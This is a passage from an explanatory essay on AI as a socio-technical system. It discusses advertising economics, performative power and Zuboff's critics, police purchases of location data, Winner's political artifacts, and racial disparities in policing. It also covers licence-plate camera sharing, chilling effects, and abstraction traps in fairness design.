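Even with a short watchlist, the number of comparisons grows with the crowd. If 50,000 people walk past cameras with a watchlist of 1,000, the program makes 50 million comparisons. At a false match rate of one in a million, it would produce about 50 false alerts. The operator can raise the threshold to reduce that number, but will then miss more of the people on the list. A live system needs a threshold set in advance, whereas a retrospective search can do without one because an examiner has time to go through the candidates.

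An officer may have only seconds to compare the two faces before the person is gone, but she can ask the person who they are, which Shute could not do with a face on a video. A false alert may therefore end after a short conversation if the officer is willing to believe the person's answer over the alert. That willingness matters even more than in a retrospective search, because no judge reviews the match before the stop.

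## Economic relations: advertising, platform power and behavioural data

Advertisers pay for most large recommenders, while police forces pay for face recognition with public money. Advertising also produces detailed records of people's behaviour, and police and immigration agencies now buy some of these records.

### How viewing becomes revenue

A feed funded by advertising earns money through a chain of five steps:

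1. **Viewing.** A person opens the site, and the recommender picks posts or videos that are likely to keep her there.
2. **Slot.** Every few items, the site leaves a space for an advertisement. The longer she stays, the more spaces it can fill.
3. **Auction.** In the moment before the space appears, software compares what different advertisers would pay for it.
4. **Payment.** The winner pays when the advertisement appears or when she clicks on it, depending on the contract.
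5. **Ranking objective.** The operator compares versions of its recommender and keeps those that bring in more revenue, or more of the viewing that revenue depends on.

Predictions of behaviour matter in ad auctions as well as in the feed. Suppose a shoe shop bids $2 per click and a bookshop bids $0.50. If the site knows nothing about the viewer, the shoe shop wins. Under a common rule, the shop pays the lowest price that would still have won, which is $0.50 per click. If the viewer has a 1% chance of clicking, the site earns an average of half a cent each time it shows the ad.

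Now suppose the site's records show that she often reads about books, and the software estimates a 5% chance that she will click on the bookshop's advertisement. The bookshop's bid is worth 2.5 cents per showing (5% of $0.50), compared with 2 cents for the shoe shop (1% of $2). The bookshop wins and pays $0.40 a click, the lowest bid that would have beaten the shoe shop. The site now earns an average of 2 cents per showing, four times as much as before, although she will probably still ignore the advertisement.

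Meta (2026), which owns Facebook and Instagram, reported $196.2 billion in advertising revenue for 2025, almost 98% of its total revenue. It showed 12% more advertisements than the year before and charged 9% more for each, which together account for the 22% rise in advertising revenue (1.12 × 1.09 ≈ 1.22). The number of daily users grew by only about 7%, so the average user probably saw more advertisements, because of longer visits, more slots per visit or both.

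Alphabet, which owns Google and YouTube, depends less on advertising but earns more from it. According to *Item 1A. Risk Factors*, part of the company's annual filing, online advertising brought in more than 70% of its revenue in 2025. Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* put total revenue above $400 billion, so advertising must have brought in more than $280 billion.

A ranking formula such as LinkedIn's may contain no prices. Money affects the ranking indirectly, by influencing what the operator chooses to predict and which version it keeps. A subscription service needs its subscribers to renew, but it has a weaker reason than an ad-funded service to lengthen each visit, because a subscriber who watches one excellent film a week pays the same as one who watches every night.

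### Where the parties' interests conflict

Viewers want something worth watching, few interruptions and some control over their data. Creators want an audience and, on some sites, a share of the advertising revenue. Advertisers want customers they would not otherwise have, and care about viewing only as a way to reach them. The operator wants revenue, and has to keep the other three groups on the site to earn it. These interests often coincide, as when a viewer finds a video she loves next to an advertisement for something she needs.

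They conflict over how much a site should know about its viewers. In the European Union, Meta offers an option called Less Personalized Ads, which uses less personal information to choose advertisements. A viewer who values privacy may prefer it even if the advertisements interest her less.

Advertisers have reason to object to losing data about what people do outside Meta's own sites. In experiments with more than 70,000 advertisers, Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues (2022, *Estimating the Value of Offsite Data to Advertisers on Meta*) estimated that the median cost of gaining one extra customer was about $44 with this data and would have been about $60 without it. If advertisers respond to the higher cost by bidding less, the operator loses revenue, and so do any creators who receive a share.

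Meta told investors in January 2026 that it had agreed further changes to the option with the European Commission, and warned that legal and regulatory pressure in Europe and the United States could significantly affect its business. Viewers who wanted more privacy had little bargaining power, and the change came through a regulator.

### Performative power

An operator can act against its users' interests only as far as its choices affect what they do. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, proposed a way to measure this. A firm's performative power is the largest average change in people's behaviour that it could cause by choosing a different algorithm:

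P = sup_f (1/|U|) Σᵤ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

Here U is the group of people under study, such as viewers or creators, and f is any algorithm the firm could choose. z(u) is what person u does now, and z_f(u) is what she would do under f. The function "dist" measures the difference between them, and E averages over chance. The formula averages the changes across the group and takes the highest value that any available algorithm could produce ("sup").

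Suppose a site has two viewers. Ana watches 20 minutes of news a day and Ben watches 30. Under another ranking, Ana would watch 30 minutes and Ben 20. Average viewing would stay at 25 minutes, so an analyst who looked only at the average would see no effect. But each person's viewing would change by 10 minutes, so the site's power over news viewing is at least 10 minutes a day per viewer.

Outsiders cannot test every algorithm a company might use, but the effect of any one of them sets a minimum for how much the company can influence users' behaviour. Hardt and colleagues applied this reasoning to a study of search advertising by Narayanan and Kalyanam, which compared advertisements that scored just high enough for the first position with others that just missed it. Moving from second to first position raised clicks per showing by 0.0048 from about 0.0233, an increase of 21%, or about 28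 clicks per thousand showings instead of 23.

A search company could swap the top two advertisements for everyone, so its performative power over these clicks is at least 0.0048. This estimate assumes that the advertisements one person sees do not affect what another person clicks on. It also covers only one small change to the ranking, and a company could make much bigger ones. In online experiments described in the 2023 survey *Performative Prediction*, consistently moving search results down distorted traffic at the first position by as much as 66%.

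The survey adds that a firm needs both strong control over what happens on its own pages and a large share of the relevant traffic. If a search engine could redirect 66% of the clicks it sends to hotels but supplied only 10% of the hotels' visitors, it could redirect less than 7% of their total visits.

Economists usually judge market power by how far a firm can raise its price above cost, or by its market share. Neither works well for a free feed, because viewers pay no price and market share may count an abandoned account the same as one used for three hours a day. Performative power, the extent to which an operator can change people's behaviour, can be measured without a list of competitors. A rival site that a regulator overlooks still affects the result, because people who can easily leave have less reason to adapt to what the operator wants.

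Hardt and colleagues model people who change their behaviour to get a favourable decision from an algorithm, as creators might shorten their videos to rank higher. In the model, a creator accepts such changes only if the burden is no greater than the site's advantage over her best alternative. A monopoly that can tailor its decisions to each person has the most power, while two competing firms that are perfect substitutes can both have none. Real sites fall somewhere between, because a creator can open an account elsewhere in minutes but her followers may not come with her.

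Performative power also limits what a firm can gain by making people more predictable, as the best model did in the example with football videos. Hardt and colleagues prove that

PR(θ_SL) ≤ PR(θ_PO) + 4LP

where θ_SL is a model trained on existing data, θ_PO is the performatively optimal model, and PR is each model's average error on the data it brings about. L is how sharply the error can change when behaviour changes. If P is close to zero, ordinary training is almost as good as the best possible steering. A firm with high performative power may have much more to gain from changing what people do, though the inequality does not guarantee it.

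A regulator would need further evidence to show that power in this sense had left people worse off, because the first advertisement gets more clicks whether the offer is a bargain or a fraud.

### Zuboff's argument and its critics

Shoshana Zuboff, a professor emerita at Harvard Business School, argues that steering is exactly what the largest technology companies are driven to do. Her book *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019) makes a long historical case, but the core of the argument has four premises:

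1. Companies record more of people's behaviour than they need to provide and improve their services. Zuboff calls the excess "behavioural surplus".
2. They turn this surplus into predictions of what people will do.
3. They sell the predictions to other businesses, chiefly advertisers.
4. Buyers pay more for surer predictions, and the surest way to predict behaviour is to influence it. Competition therefore pushes companies from watching people towards steering them.

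Zuboff concludes that this is a new form of capitalism and a threat to people's ability to direct their own lives.

The first premise is plainly true of some products. A torch app, for example, does not need its user's location. The premise is harder to apply to a recommender, because the same viewing record can help choose both the next video and the next advertisement. In his review *Capitalism's New Clothes* (2019), the technology critic Evgeny Morozov objects that Zuboff is too relaxed about data that companies use to improve their services, since better services can also entrench a company's position. He also thinks that the ordinary pursuit of profit explains most of what she attributes to a new economic logic. This challenges her claim that surveillance capitalism is new, but companies would collect the data whichever explanation is right.

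The second premise holds in a modest form, since companies can profit from behavioural data without knowing anyone very well. The bookshop in the auction gained from the prediction even though the viewer would probably ignore its advertisement, because a 5% chance of a response is better than a 1% chance.

Meta sells advertisers space to show ads to people its software has selected. Its predictions affect which advertisers win that space and at what price, but Meta does not normally give advertisers the predictions themselves. Advertisers therefore usually buy something slightly different from what the third premise describes.

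An accurate prediction of who will buy can also be worth little to an advertiser, because those people may buy without seeing the advertisement. In *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (2015), Blake, Nosko and Tadelis report experiments in which eBay stopped paying for some search advertisements. When it stopped advertising on searches for its own name, nearly all the visitors who would have clicked the advertisements arrived through the free results instead. Other search advertisements did attract new and infrequent customers, but most of the money went on regular customers whose purchases the advertisements did not affect.

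Wernerfelt and colleagues' results are more favourable to targeting, because extra data made customers cheaper to gain. One of the researchers worked at Meta, which benefits from that conclusion, but the evidence comes from experiments and the effect is large. Still, a typical advertiser spent $44 on each extra customer, so most people who saw the advertisements probably did nothing differently.

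This makes the fourth premise the weakest. Leslie and colleagues take a view close to Zuboff's in their primer, which states that "data-driven behavioural manipulation" has bolstered the revenues of large platforms. But high revenues are poor evidence of manipulation, because advertisers also pay to find people who already want what they sell. Cory Doctorow, a writer and digital rights campaigner, argues in *How to Destroy Surveillance Capitalism* (2020) that Zuboff gives too much credit to the industry's claims about its power to persuade. He thinks the companies' power comes mainly from monopoly, which lets them decide what people find when they search.

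The search advertising study fits Doctorow's account fairly well, since moving an advertisement up one place could bring it 21% more clicks without a psychological profile of anyone. But it also shows that an operator can steer behaviour. In Zuboff's best example, the mobile game Pokémon Go, businesses paid for the game to bring players to their premises. Companies can clearly sell influence over clicks and visits. The feed experiments mostly found small effects on political attitudes, so they give much less support to the idea that companies can reshape what people believe or value.

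Monopoly and surveillance may also reinforce each other. Hardt and colleagues find that personalisation, which requires data, increases a monopoly's performative power in their model. Breaking up a dominant company could reduce its power to steer people but leave several smaller companies still recording what people do. Those records can cause harm even if the advertising they were collected for is barely effective.

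### Government purchases of behavioural data

An advertising auction can reveal where someone is. When an app offers an ad slot to outside bidders, it may send all of them, including those that lose, the phone's advertising identifier and location so that they can decide how much to bid. Data brokers, companies that collect and resell personal information, can build a history of a phone's movements from such records or from software inside apps. The identifier contains no name, but a phone that is at one house every night and one office every weekday is usually easy to connect to a person.

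Cox (2026) reports in *CBP Tapped Into the Online Advertising Ecosystem To Track Peoples’ Movements* that US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) has used online advertising data to track phones. He cites an internal document from CBP's parent department, the Department of Homeland Security. He also reports that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), another part of the department, has bought access to similar tools. A leaked list of the surveillance tools available across ICE, which Techdirt summarised in July 2026, includes location data harvested from smartphones.

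Local police have also bought such data. The Associated Press reported in 2022 that Fog Data Science had sold police departments a tool for searching the movements of phones by their advertising identifiers, for as little as $7,500 a year. The price was low partly because advertising had already paid for much of the data collection.

Agencies also buy records unrelated to advertising. When someone opens a credit card, the credit bureaus Equifax and Experian pass identifying details from her file to the information company Thomson Reuters, according to Raw Story's *Privacy nightmare unleashed as Trump's ICE finds 'unregulated' way to track people* (2026). These details, known as header data, include her address. ICE can get them without a warrant through a $125 million deal with Thomson Reuters, according to Toohey's *Open a credit card, and ICE learns where you live* (2026).

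There may be more cases than these, because agencies disclose little. In September 2026 the office that oversees US intelligence agencies published its first report on their purchases of commercial data, with figures on how much sensitive data they buy. Sherman (2026), in *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement’s Data-Buying Transparency?*, argues that Congress should require the same openness from federal law enforcement. Better software could make purchased records more useful. Patel (2026), in *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, warns that the Pentagon's access to commercial language models gives it a surveillance tool that it could use against Americans.

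A purchase of this kind connects two systems with different functions. If a broker sells ICE the location of someone playing a free phone game, the player supplies data to a surveillance system she may not know exists. The connection also affects whom the agency can see. Someone who pays for ad-free apps and turns off tracking may hardly appear in the data, while a neighbour who does neither may appear every few minutes.

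### The law after *Chatrie*

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution restricts government searches, and police generally need a warrant for one. McKenna (2023), in *Why US agencies buy personal info and what it means*, pointed out that the law limited how the government could gather personal information but did little to restrict buying it. A Supreme Court decision in June 2026 made the legality of some purchases less certain.

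The US Supreme Court case *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) arose from the search for a man who had robbed a credit union in Virginia. Police obtained a warrant requiring Google to search its location records for phones within 150 metres of the building around the time of the robbery. Google eventually identified three users, including Okello Chatrie. Google's Location History service had recorded each phone's position about every two minutes, to within roughly twenty metres.

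The government argued that Chatrie had lost any reasonable expectation of privacy by letting Google keep his data. The Court disagreed, six to three, and held that police conducted a search when they acquired the data. It reasoned that location records are far more revealing than bank records or lists of telephone numbers, and that phone users do not share their movements with the service in the normal sense of wanting someone else to see them. It also rejected the argument that a short period of tracking does not count as a search.

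The Court did not decide in *Chatrie* whether the warrant was valid, as Solove (2026) explains in *When Can the Government Get Your Data?*. He answers "Maybe" to the question of whether the government can still buy personal data from brokers.

The Court's reasoning gives opponents of these purchases a good argument. Locations from advertising auctions can reveal the same visits to clinics and churches, and few people who play a game intend to share their location with strangers. Any constitutional protection for the location records Google holds is much weaker if an agency can buy similar records from someone else.

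The government could reply that a warrant forces a company to hand over data, while a broker sells it willingly to many customers. It could also point out that the Court compared Location History to a personal journal, which users consult for themselves, and that nobody uses a broker's file that way. Credit header data would be even harder to protect under *Chatrie*, because an address reveals much less than a record of someone's movements and is closer to the bank records that the Court treated as different.

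Regulators can also act against the companies that sell the data. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 in favour of the Federal Communications Commission's effort to fine AT&T and Verizon for selling access to customers' locations, as Techdirt reported. Those fines enforce duties that apply to telephone companies, so they do not stop an app or an advertising broker from selling the same phone's location data.

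## Political relations: who is watched and who decides

Courts can limit what police collect or buy, but within those limits somebody still chooses which streets get cameras and whose names go on a list. Leslie and colleagues call police surveillance socio-technical partly because of such choices, which in their view link people to "the centres of power in society". Their claim could mean only that powerful people decide how to use neutral equipment, or it could mean that some equipment favours particular arrangements of power, whoever uses it.

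### Winner's two theses

In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, the American political theorist Langdon Winner (1980) defends two theses about how equipment itself can be political. He defines politics as arrangements of power and authority among people, and what people do within those arrangements.

The design of a device can settle a dispute. In the 1880s, the Chicago manufacturer Cyrus McCormick II spent about $500,000 on moulding machines for his foundry to replace the men who had organised a union. The machines made worse castings than his skilled workers had, at a higher cost, and the company gave them up after three years, but by then McCormick had replaced the organisers.

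A design can also have political effects that nobody intended. Researchers at the University of California developed a tomato harvester that cost more than $50,000, so only large farms could use it profitably. California had about 4,000 tomato growers in the early 1960s and about 600 in 1973. By the late 1970s the machine had also eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. Winner accepts that nobody plotted this and blames a long-standing pattern in which public research served large farms.

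Winner also argues that some technologies require a particular form of authority, or at least suit it much better than the alternatives. His clearest case is the atomic bomb, which needs a strict chain of command in any country that holds it. Solar power is a weaker case, because its advocates thought it suited local democratic control but did not claim it required democracy.

A network of licence plate cameras resembles solar power more than the bomb, because it suits centralised surveillance but doesn't require it. A camera could compare each plate with a list of stolen cars and immediately delete any that don't match. Keeping every record for weeks is a design choice. It lets police find out where an innocent driver went last Tuesday, and it may be made before anyone has debated whether they should be able to. Winner adds that people have the most freedom to choose when a technology is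 new, because money, equipment and habits later make the choice hard to reverse.

### The Long Island bridges

Winner's most famous example is weaker than these. Robert Moses directed public works in New York from the 1920s to the 1970s. In Winner's account, he built about 200 overpasses on Long Island too low for buses, in order to keep poor and Black people, who usually used public transport, away from Jones Beach. Winner took the story from Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Moses.

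Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, traced the claim about Moses's motive to two interviews, one with an engineer who had worked for Moses and one with a planner who noticed the low bridges decades later. Joerges also found that American parkways generally excluded buses and lorries, so Moses could hardly have admitted buses. People could reach Long Island's beaches by other roads, although Moses vetoed a railway branch to Jones Beach.

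Later measurements partly support Caro. Thomas Campanella, a historian of city planning, had long doubted the story, as he explains in Bunk's *The True Measure of Robert Moses (and His Racist Bridges)*, though he thought the evidence of Moses's bigotry was overwhelming. He compared 20 bridges on Moses's Southern State Parkway with 20 on other parkways of the period. According to Planetizen's *Robert Moses, Robert Caro Back in the News*, Moses's bridges were substantially lower. NYC Urbanism's *Robert Moses' Low Parkway Bridges* gives their average eastbound clearance as 107.6 inches, just under nine feet.

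These figures make it more likely that Moses wanted the bridges low, but they cannot show why. They also do not show that the bridges kept anyone out, since the ban on buses already did that. The bridges could, however, make the ban harder to reverse, because a later official could repeal a rule quickly but would need years to rebuild 200 overpasses.

Joerges doubts that any object has power because of its physical form. This is his main objection, and he explains in *Scams Cannot be Busted* (1999), a reply to critics, that it does not depend on Moses's motives. In his view, an object's effects depend on who has a recognised right to use it and who can speak for it. This is largely true of police cameras, because an administrator can change who may search their records without touching the hardware. But location still matters, because nobody can search footage of a street that had no camera.

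Winner's McCormick and tomato harvester examples hold up despite the criticism of his bridge example. The tomato harvester's price was a real obstacle for small farms, but it did so much damage only because of how Californians owned and worked the land. A moderate version of Winner's thesis therefore seems right, in which equipment can shift power to an extent that depends on the rules and economic relations around it.

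### Points for being stopped

Rules and software worked together in this way in the Los Angeles Police Department, which the sociologist Sarah Brayne studied for two and a half years. Her 2017 article draws on interviews with and observations of 75 people, and on rides in patrol cars and a helicopter.

In 2011 the Los Angeles Police Department began a programme called Operation LASER, which used points to rank people in one low-income division. Officers gave a person five points each for a violent criminal history, a known gang affiliation, a previous arrest with a handgun, and being on parole or probation. Every contact with the police added one point. Officers recorded these contacts on cards, along with the person's address, vehicle and companions.

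Officers could not legally stop someone just for having a high score, so they looked for other reasons. One told Brayne that he might stop a man for jaywalking one day and for not using his turn signal the next, and the two stops would add two points to the man's score.

Suppose two men each start with ten points, five for being on parole and five for gang affiliation. Officers stop one of them twice a week for five weeks and never stop the other. Each stop adds a point even if it uncovers no crime, so the man they stopped now has 20 points, as many as someone who meets all four of the five-point criteria. The urn model of predictive policing, by contrast, adds a ball only when an officer discovers a crime.

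The department's databases also produced daily lists of the twelve "worst" chronic offenders, according to Life & Letters (2020), a University of Texas magazine. A drawback of a fixed-length list is that it always includes twelve people, even if crime falls.

Officers told Brayne they adopted the points partly to comply with rules against targeting people by race or gang membership. One captain called the approach "just math". Brayne thinks the scores mostly repeated officers' existing judgements in numerical form. She found a bigger change in the data about people who had never had contact with the police. Software from Palantir could link a person of interest to relatives, co-workers, cars and phone numbers. Past searches also became data, and one detective checked how often other officers had looked up a name, reasoning that police would rarely search for someone who had done nothing wrong.

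The police were less willing to be tracked themselves. Patrol cars had devices that could report their location every five seconds, but the department left the devices off because the officers' union objected. Officers instead typed in their locations by hand and reported how many minutes they had spent in the areas that prediction software had selected. According to the legal site Jotwell's review of Brayne's later book, officers also complained of the department's "data greed" and of pressure to fill in contact cards. The people on the lists had no representative comparable to the officers' union and may not have known they had a score.

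Brayne chose Los Angeles because its police were unusually advanced in their use of data, so her findings may not apply to ordinary departments. She also cannot tell from her interviews how many stops the points caused, because some of those men would have attracted attention anyway. She acknowledges that better information could make officers rely less on stereotypes, and that the same records could expose police misconduct. The department ended Operation LASER in 2019, after its inspector general criticised how officers had selected people for it.

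### Where patrols and cameras go

*Smartphone Data Reveal Neighborhood-Level Racial Disparities in Police Presence* (Chen, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) uses phone data to map the movements of nearly 10,000 officers in 21 of the largest American cities. Police spent 0.36% more time in a neighbourhood for each additional percentage point of Black residents. If this relation holds across the full range, a neighbourhood that is 70% Black would receive about 18% more police time than one that is 20% Black.

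The disparity remained after Chen and colleagues controlled for population density, socioeconomic status and demand for policing due to crime. It may be smaller in cities with more Black police supervisors, but there was no such pattern for Black officers in general. Supervisors may have more influence over where patrols go.

The timing of the disparity also suggests that it develops as officers respond to events and decide where to drive. A summary in UCLA Anderson Review reports no racial skew in the first hour of a shift, but more police presence in Black neighbourhoods around the third hour. If the beats that commanders assign were the main cause, the difference should appear from the start.

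No public list covers all surveillance cameras, so *Surveilling Surveillance* (2021) used software to look for them in street-level photographs of 16 cities, and people checked the results. Boston and New York had almost four times as many cameras per kilometre of road as Seattle and Los Angeles. In the American cities, cameras were more common in neighbourhoods with more non-white residents, even after adjusting for land use.

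This count includes private cameras, so it doesn't directly show where police chose to put theirs. It also misses indoor cameras and any that the photographs did not capture. The estimate for New York was 10,100, although the police reportedly had access to 18,000. Brayne provides more direct evidence about police equipment, showing that Los Angeles placed its licence plate readers according to crime statistics. Any bias in those statistics could affect whose cars the plate readers recorded.

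### Crime, demand and past policing

Police can reply that they go where people need them. Crime varies between neighbourhoods, and many residents of heavily policed areas do not want officers to leave. In a 2020 Gallup poll, 61% of Black Americans wanted police to keep spending the same amount of time in their area, and another 20% wanted them to spend more.

Calls from the public also start many encounters. *A Causal Framework to Evaluate Racial Bias in Law Enforcement Systems* (2024) found that 21,130 of the 34,009 stops recorded in New York from 2018 to 2020, or 62%, followed emergency calls. Patrol decisions alone therefore cannot explain who gets stopped. But only about one call in a thousand led to a stop, and the paper concludes that biased police action was probably the main reason for the racial disparity. Callers may also be prejudiced, so a crime victim did not necessarily request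 a stop that followed a call.

Police crime statistics cannot settle the argument because they depend partly on where police have patrolled and on who reports crime. *How crime data incompleteness shapes ethnic disparities in predictive policing*, a study of Chicago, used them anyway, partly because no better record exists for each area. Chen and colleagues adjusted police presence for crime, but this adjustment is only as reliable as the available measure of crime.

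Several other kinds of data would help:

- **Victim surveys.** If police simply follow need, neighbourhoods with similar levels of victimisation in surveys and similar numbers of calls should receive similar police time, whatever their racial make-up.
- **Uncommitted time.** Dispatch records can separate the minutes officers spend answering calls from the minutes when they choose where to go. A racial gap only in the uncommitted minutes would be hard to attribute to callers.
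- **People on the street.** Residents are not the only people whom police can stop. *Causal inference and racial bias in policing* (2024) uses phone mobility data to estimate who was actually present in different parts of New York. The city's stop records contain more than five million entries for 2003 to 2013, but they leave out everyone whom officers saw and did not stop.
- **Rejected sites.** A city could publish the places it considered for cameras and did not choose. If these had as much crime as the chosen sites but fewer minority residents, crime would not explain the difference.

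Searches provide another test, because an officer either finds something illegal or does not. For *A large-scale analysis of racial disparities in police stops*, Pierson, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2017) collected records of more than 60 million state patrol stops in 20 states. Officers stopped Black drivers more often than their share of the driving-age population would suggest, and Hispanic drivers less often. Pierson and colleagues caution that such figures may reflect differences in driving, so they also compared how often officers searched each group with how often the searches found contraband. They concluded that officers searched Black and Hispanic drivers on weaker evidence than white drivers.

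Comparing search success rates alone can mislead. Suppose officers search anyone who seems at least 10% likely to be carrying drugs. In one group, every driver they search has a 15% chance of carrying them. In another, half have a 15% chance and half have a 75% chance. Searches succeed 15% of the time in the first group and 45% of the time in the second, although officers applied the same standard to both. A threshold test tries to avoid this problem by estimating the officers' standard from search rates and success rates together.

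*The Cross-Context Threshold Test* (2026) applies a newer version of this method to New York's stops, accounting for whether darkness made drivers or pedestrians hard to see. Like the older version, it concludes that police favoured white people. It also compares precincts, so that auditors can concentrate on those where several tests find a large disparity. These methods can detect unequal treatment after an officer has met someone, but they cannot show whether the officer should have been on that street.

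Need and past policing can both contribute to the difference. A neighbourhood may have more crime than average and still have more police than its crime justifies. The phone and search data make it hard to believe that need explains the whole difference, but they do not measure how much of it is due to past policing.

### Licence plate cameras and shared searches

A further problem with licence plate cameras is that one town decides where to put them, but many other agencies can use what they record. The plate readers Brayne saw in Los Angeles took two photographs of every passing car, one of the plate and one of the vehicle, and stored them with the time and location. Flock Safety, an Atlanta company, has built a national network of similar cameras. Its software also records a car's make, colour and features such as a roof rack, so an officer can search without knowing the plate number.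 The company normally deletes records after 30 days, but customers can choose another period.

An officer searches the network by entering a plate or a description, along with a reason. The officer can search the department's own cameras, those of agencies that have agreed to share, or a much larger state or national pool. Departments that join the national pool open their own cameras to the other members. A town that buys cameras to find stolen cars may therefore end up supplying records to agencies its voters don't know about.

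These searches can help police solve serious crimes. A sergeant told Brayne about a body left in a remote place near a plate reader. The reader had recorded three cars around the right time, from Utah, New Mexico and Compton, near Los Angeles. Police assumed that the Compton car was the most likely to be involved, traced its registered owner and found a gang connection that helped them obtain a search warrant. They then arrested a suspect. The reader narrowed the search to three cars, but police decided which one to investigate first.

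Immigration enforcement has become the most disputed use of Flock's network. In May 2025 the news site 404 Media obtained search logs from police in Danville, Illinois, and reported that local and state officers around the country had made more than 4,000 searches that were for federal agencies or appeared to concern immigration. Immigration and Customs Enforcement had no contract with Flock at the time. In August 2025 Flock acknowledged running pilot programmes with two federal agencies that carry out immigration enforcement, and said it had paused the pilots.

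A University of Washington study later that year found that at least eight police agencies in Washington State had shared their cameras directly with the US Border Patrol. The Border Patrol also appeared to have searched the cameras of at least ten departments that had not explicitly authorised it. Search logs are good evidence that such searches took place, but officers type in the reasons themselves and can be vague, so counts of immigration-related searches based on the logs may be too low or too high. The logs also seldom show whether a search led to an arrest.

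Local governments have responded in different ways. Austin, Texas, let its plate reader programme lapse in June 2025, and Evanston, Illinois, ended its Flock contract that August. Oakland, California, approved a $2.25 million contract in December, with limits on data sharing. In February 2026, Mountain View, also in California, switched off its cameras after discovering that outside agencies had searched them without the city's permission.

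Denver's council voted unanimously in May 2025 against extending the city's Flock contract, but the mayor kept the cameras running through extensions that did not need the council's approval.

Local decisions about plate cameras still varied in November 2026. *Surveillance Daily* (2026), a digest from DeFlock The USA, a group that campaigns against the cameras, links to local news reports that the sheriff of Harris County, Texas, had tightened the rules for using them, while Walker, Michigan, had approved a contract with another supplier for plate readers and drones. It also links to a report that police in North Little Rock, Arkansas, had fired a sergeant for using Flock's system for personal reasons.

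Police departments in the United States often choose their own technology. This is partly because, as Impact of Social Sciences Blog's *Book Review* (2020) of Brayne's book explains, twentieth-century campaigns against corruption removed policing from politicians' direct control. The change made it harder for politicians to misuse the police, but it also gave voters less say over surveillance. Suppliers also influence what police buy. At industry conferences, Brayne saw sales representatives demonstrate military uses of their software and then ask police whether they would like something similar. She had expected the police to begin by explaining what they needed.

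Leslie and colleagues recommend open public deliberation about any AI system that could affect people's rights or the direction of society. A council can hold such a debate about its own cameras, but its decision doesn't cover the other towns' cameras that residents pass when they drive to work. If the council bans immigration searches but continues to share its data, an officer elsewhere can still run an immigration search for a federal agency and enter a different reason for it.

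### Lawful behaviour under surveillance

People may also change what they do because they think someone might be watching. Researchers call it a chilling effect when surveillance discourages lawful behaviour, such as attending a protest or reading about a sensitive subject.

The best-known evidence comes from Wikipedia. In *Chilling Effects* (2016), the legal scholar Jonathon Penney tracked monthly views of 48 articles on subjects related to terrorism, which readers might expect to attract the government's attention. He compared views before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks revealed the scale of internet surveillance by the US National Security Agency. Views had been rising before the leaks, dropped immediately after them, and then tended to keep falling.

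Page views record what people actually did, so they are better evidence than asking people what they would do. But Penney could not randomly choose who heard about the surveillance. Terrorism had been prominent in the news after the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013, and interest in it might have faded anyway. Comparisons with articles on other subjects make this explanation less likely but do not rule it out. Total page views also cannot show whether readers were afraid, or whether they found the same information on another site.

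In a study published the same year, the communication researcher Elizabeth Stoycheff showed American participants an invented Facebook post about US airstrikes and asked how willing they would be to comment on or share it. Some had first read a reminder that the government might monitor their online activity. Among people who considered such monitoring justified, the reminder reduced their willingness to speak when they thought most others disagreed with them. Random assignment makes this better evidence of cause and effect, but participants only reported what they would do, immediately after an obvious reminder. In daily life, people who pass the same camera every day may stop thinking about it.

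Neither study involved police cameras. Brayne's earlier research is closer to policing, though it concerns records. She found that people who had been stopped by police, arrested, convicted or imprisoned were less likely to deal with hospitals, banks, schools and formal employers, all of which keep records. They were no less likely to take part in religious or voluntary groups, which suggests that they were not simply withdrawing from society. Poverty or poor health might still explain part of why they dealt less with record-keeping institutions.

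If people avoid public services because they fear surveillance, linking more public records to police databases could make the problem worse. Los Angeles County was planning a single identifier that would connect a person's dealings with the police to their health and social services records. The stated aim was to improve services, but people who feared the police might stop using those services, and the county would then know less about the people it was trying to help.

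## Where to intervene in a socio-technical system

People who avoid a clinic because it shares records with the police will not return just because the record-matching software becomes more accurate. Cases like this suggest a practical argument for treating AI as socio-technical:

1. Harms arise from the whole system, not only from its software.
2. Correcting the software alone will therefore fail.
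3. So organisations, rules and incentives must change too.

When a harm needs several parts, changing any one of them may be enough to prevent it. If a car crashes only because worn brakes, a wet road and a tired driver came together, new brakes alone could have prevented the crash. Moving hostile posts down X's feed slightly warmed users' feelings towards the opposing party, although the rest of the site stayed the same. In simulations, discarding data on some of the crimes that officers discovered in heavily patrolled areas kept each area's share of patrols close to the right level.

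The second step is easier to defend if it claims only that tests of the software alone cannot show that correcting it will prevent the harm. Chen and Metcalf (2024) give two examples from American health care in *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy*, a brief for the Data & Society institute. One is SepsisWatch, a program at Duke University Hospital that uses machine learning to help staff identify sepsis, a deadly condition that is hard to diagnose. Its designers had planned around physicians' expertise, but nurses and technicians did most of the work of interpreting its output. The program succeeded partly because staff repaired the routines it had disrupted.

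The other example, a 2016 federal law, went badly. It required home health aides paid through Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, to log their locations and activities in an app. Legislators wanted to reduce fraud and waste, but much of an aide's work does not divide into separate tasks, and aides felt burdened and watched. Such an app could make care worse even if it recorded every visit correctly.

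Dobbe concludes that engineers can design safety only into whole systems, not into AI models alone. This is right if "safety" means an assurance that the system will not cause harm, but changing a model can still make a system safer.

### Five abstraction traps

Computer scientists often describe a component only by its inputs and outputs, a practice called abstraction. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) describes five mistakes, or traps, that designers of "fair" software can make when they leave out people and institutions.

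The framing trap is leaving out part of the system that produces the outcome. Some courts use software to estimate the risk that a defendant will miss a hearing, and its supplier may guarantee that any racial disparity stays below some limit. But judges decide whom to detain. Suppose the software recommends detaining 30 of 100 Black defendants and 30 of 100 white defendants. If judges overrule ten of the recommendations for white defendants and none of those for Black defendants, they detain 30 Black people and 20 white people, even though the software still meets the supplier's guarantee.

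Designers fall into the portability trap when they move a tool to a setting with different conditions. The anthropologist Madeleine Akrich studied light bulbs and generators developed in France that failed in West Africa. The engineers had assumed different electrical standards and not considered how villagers would share a generator or pay for electricity. Similarly, two courts may have different concerns about fairness, so a risk score designed for one may not suit the other.

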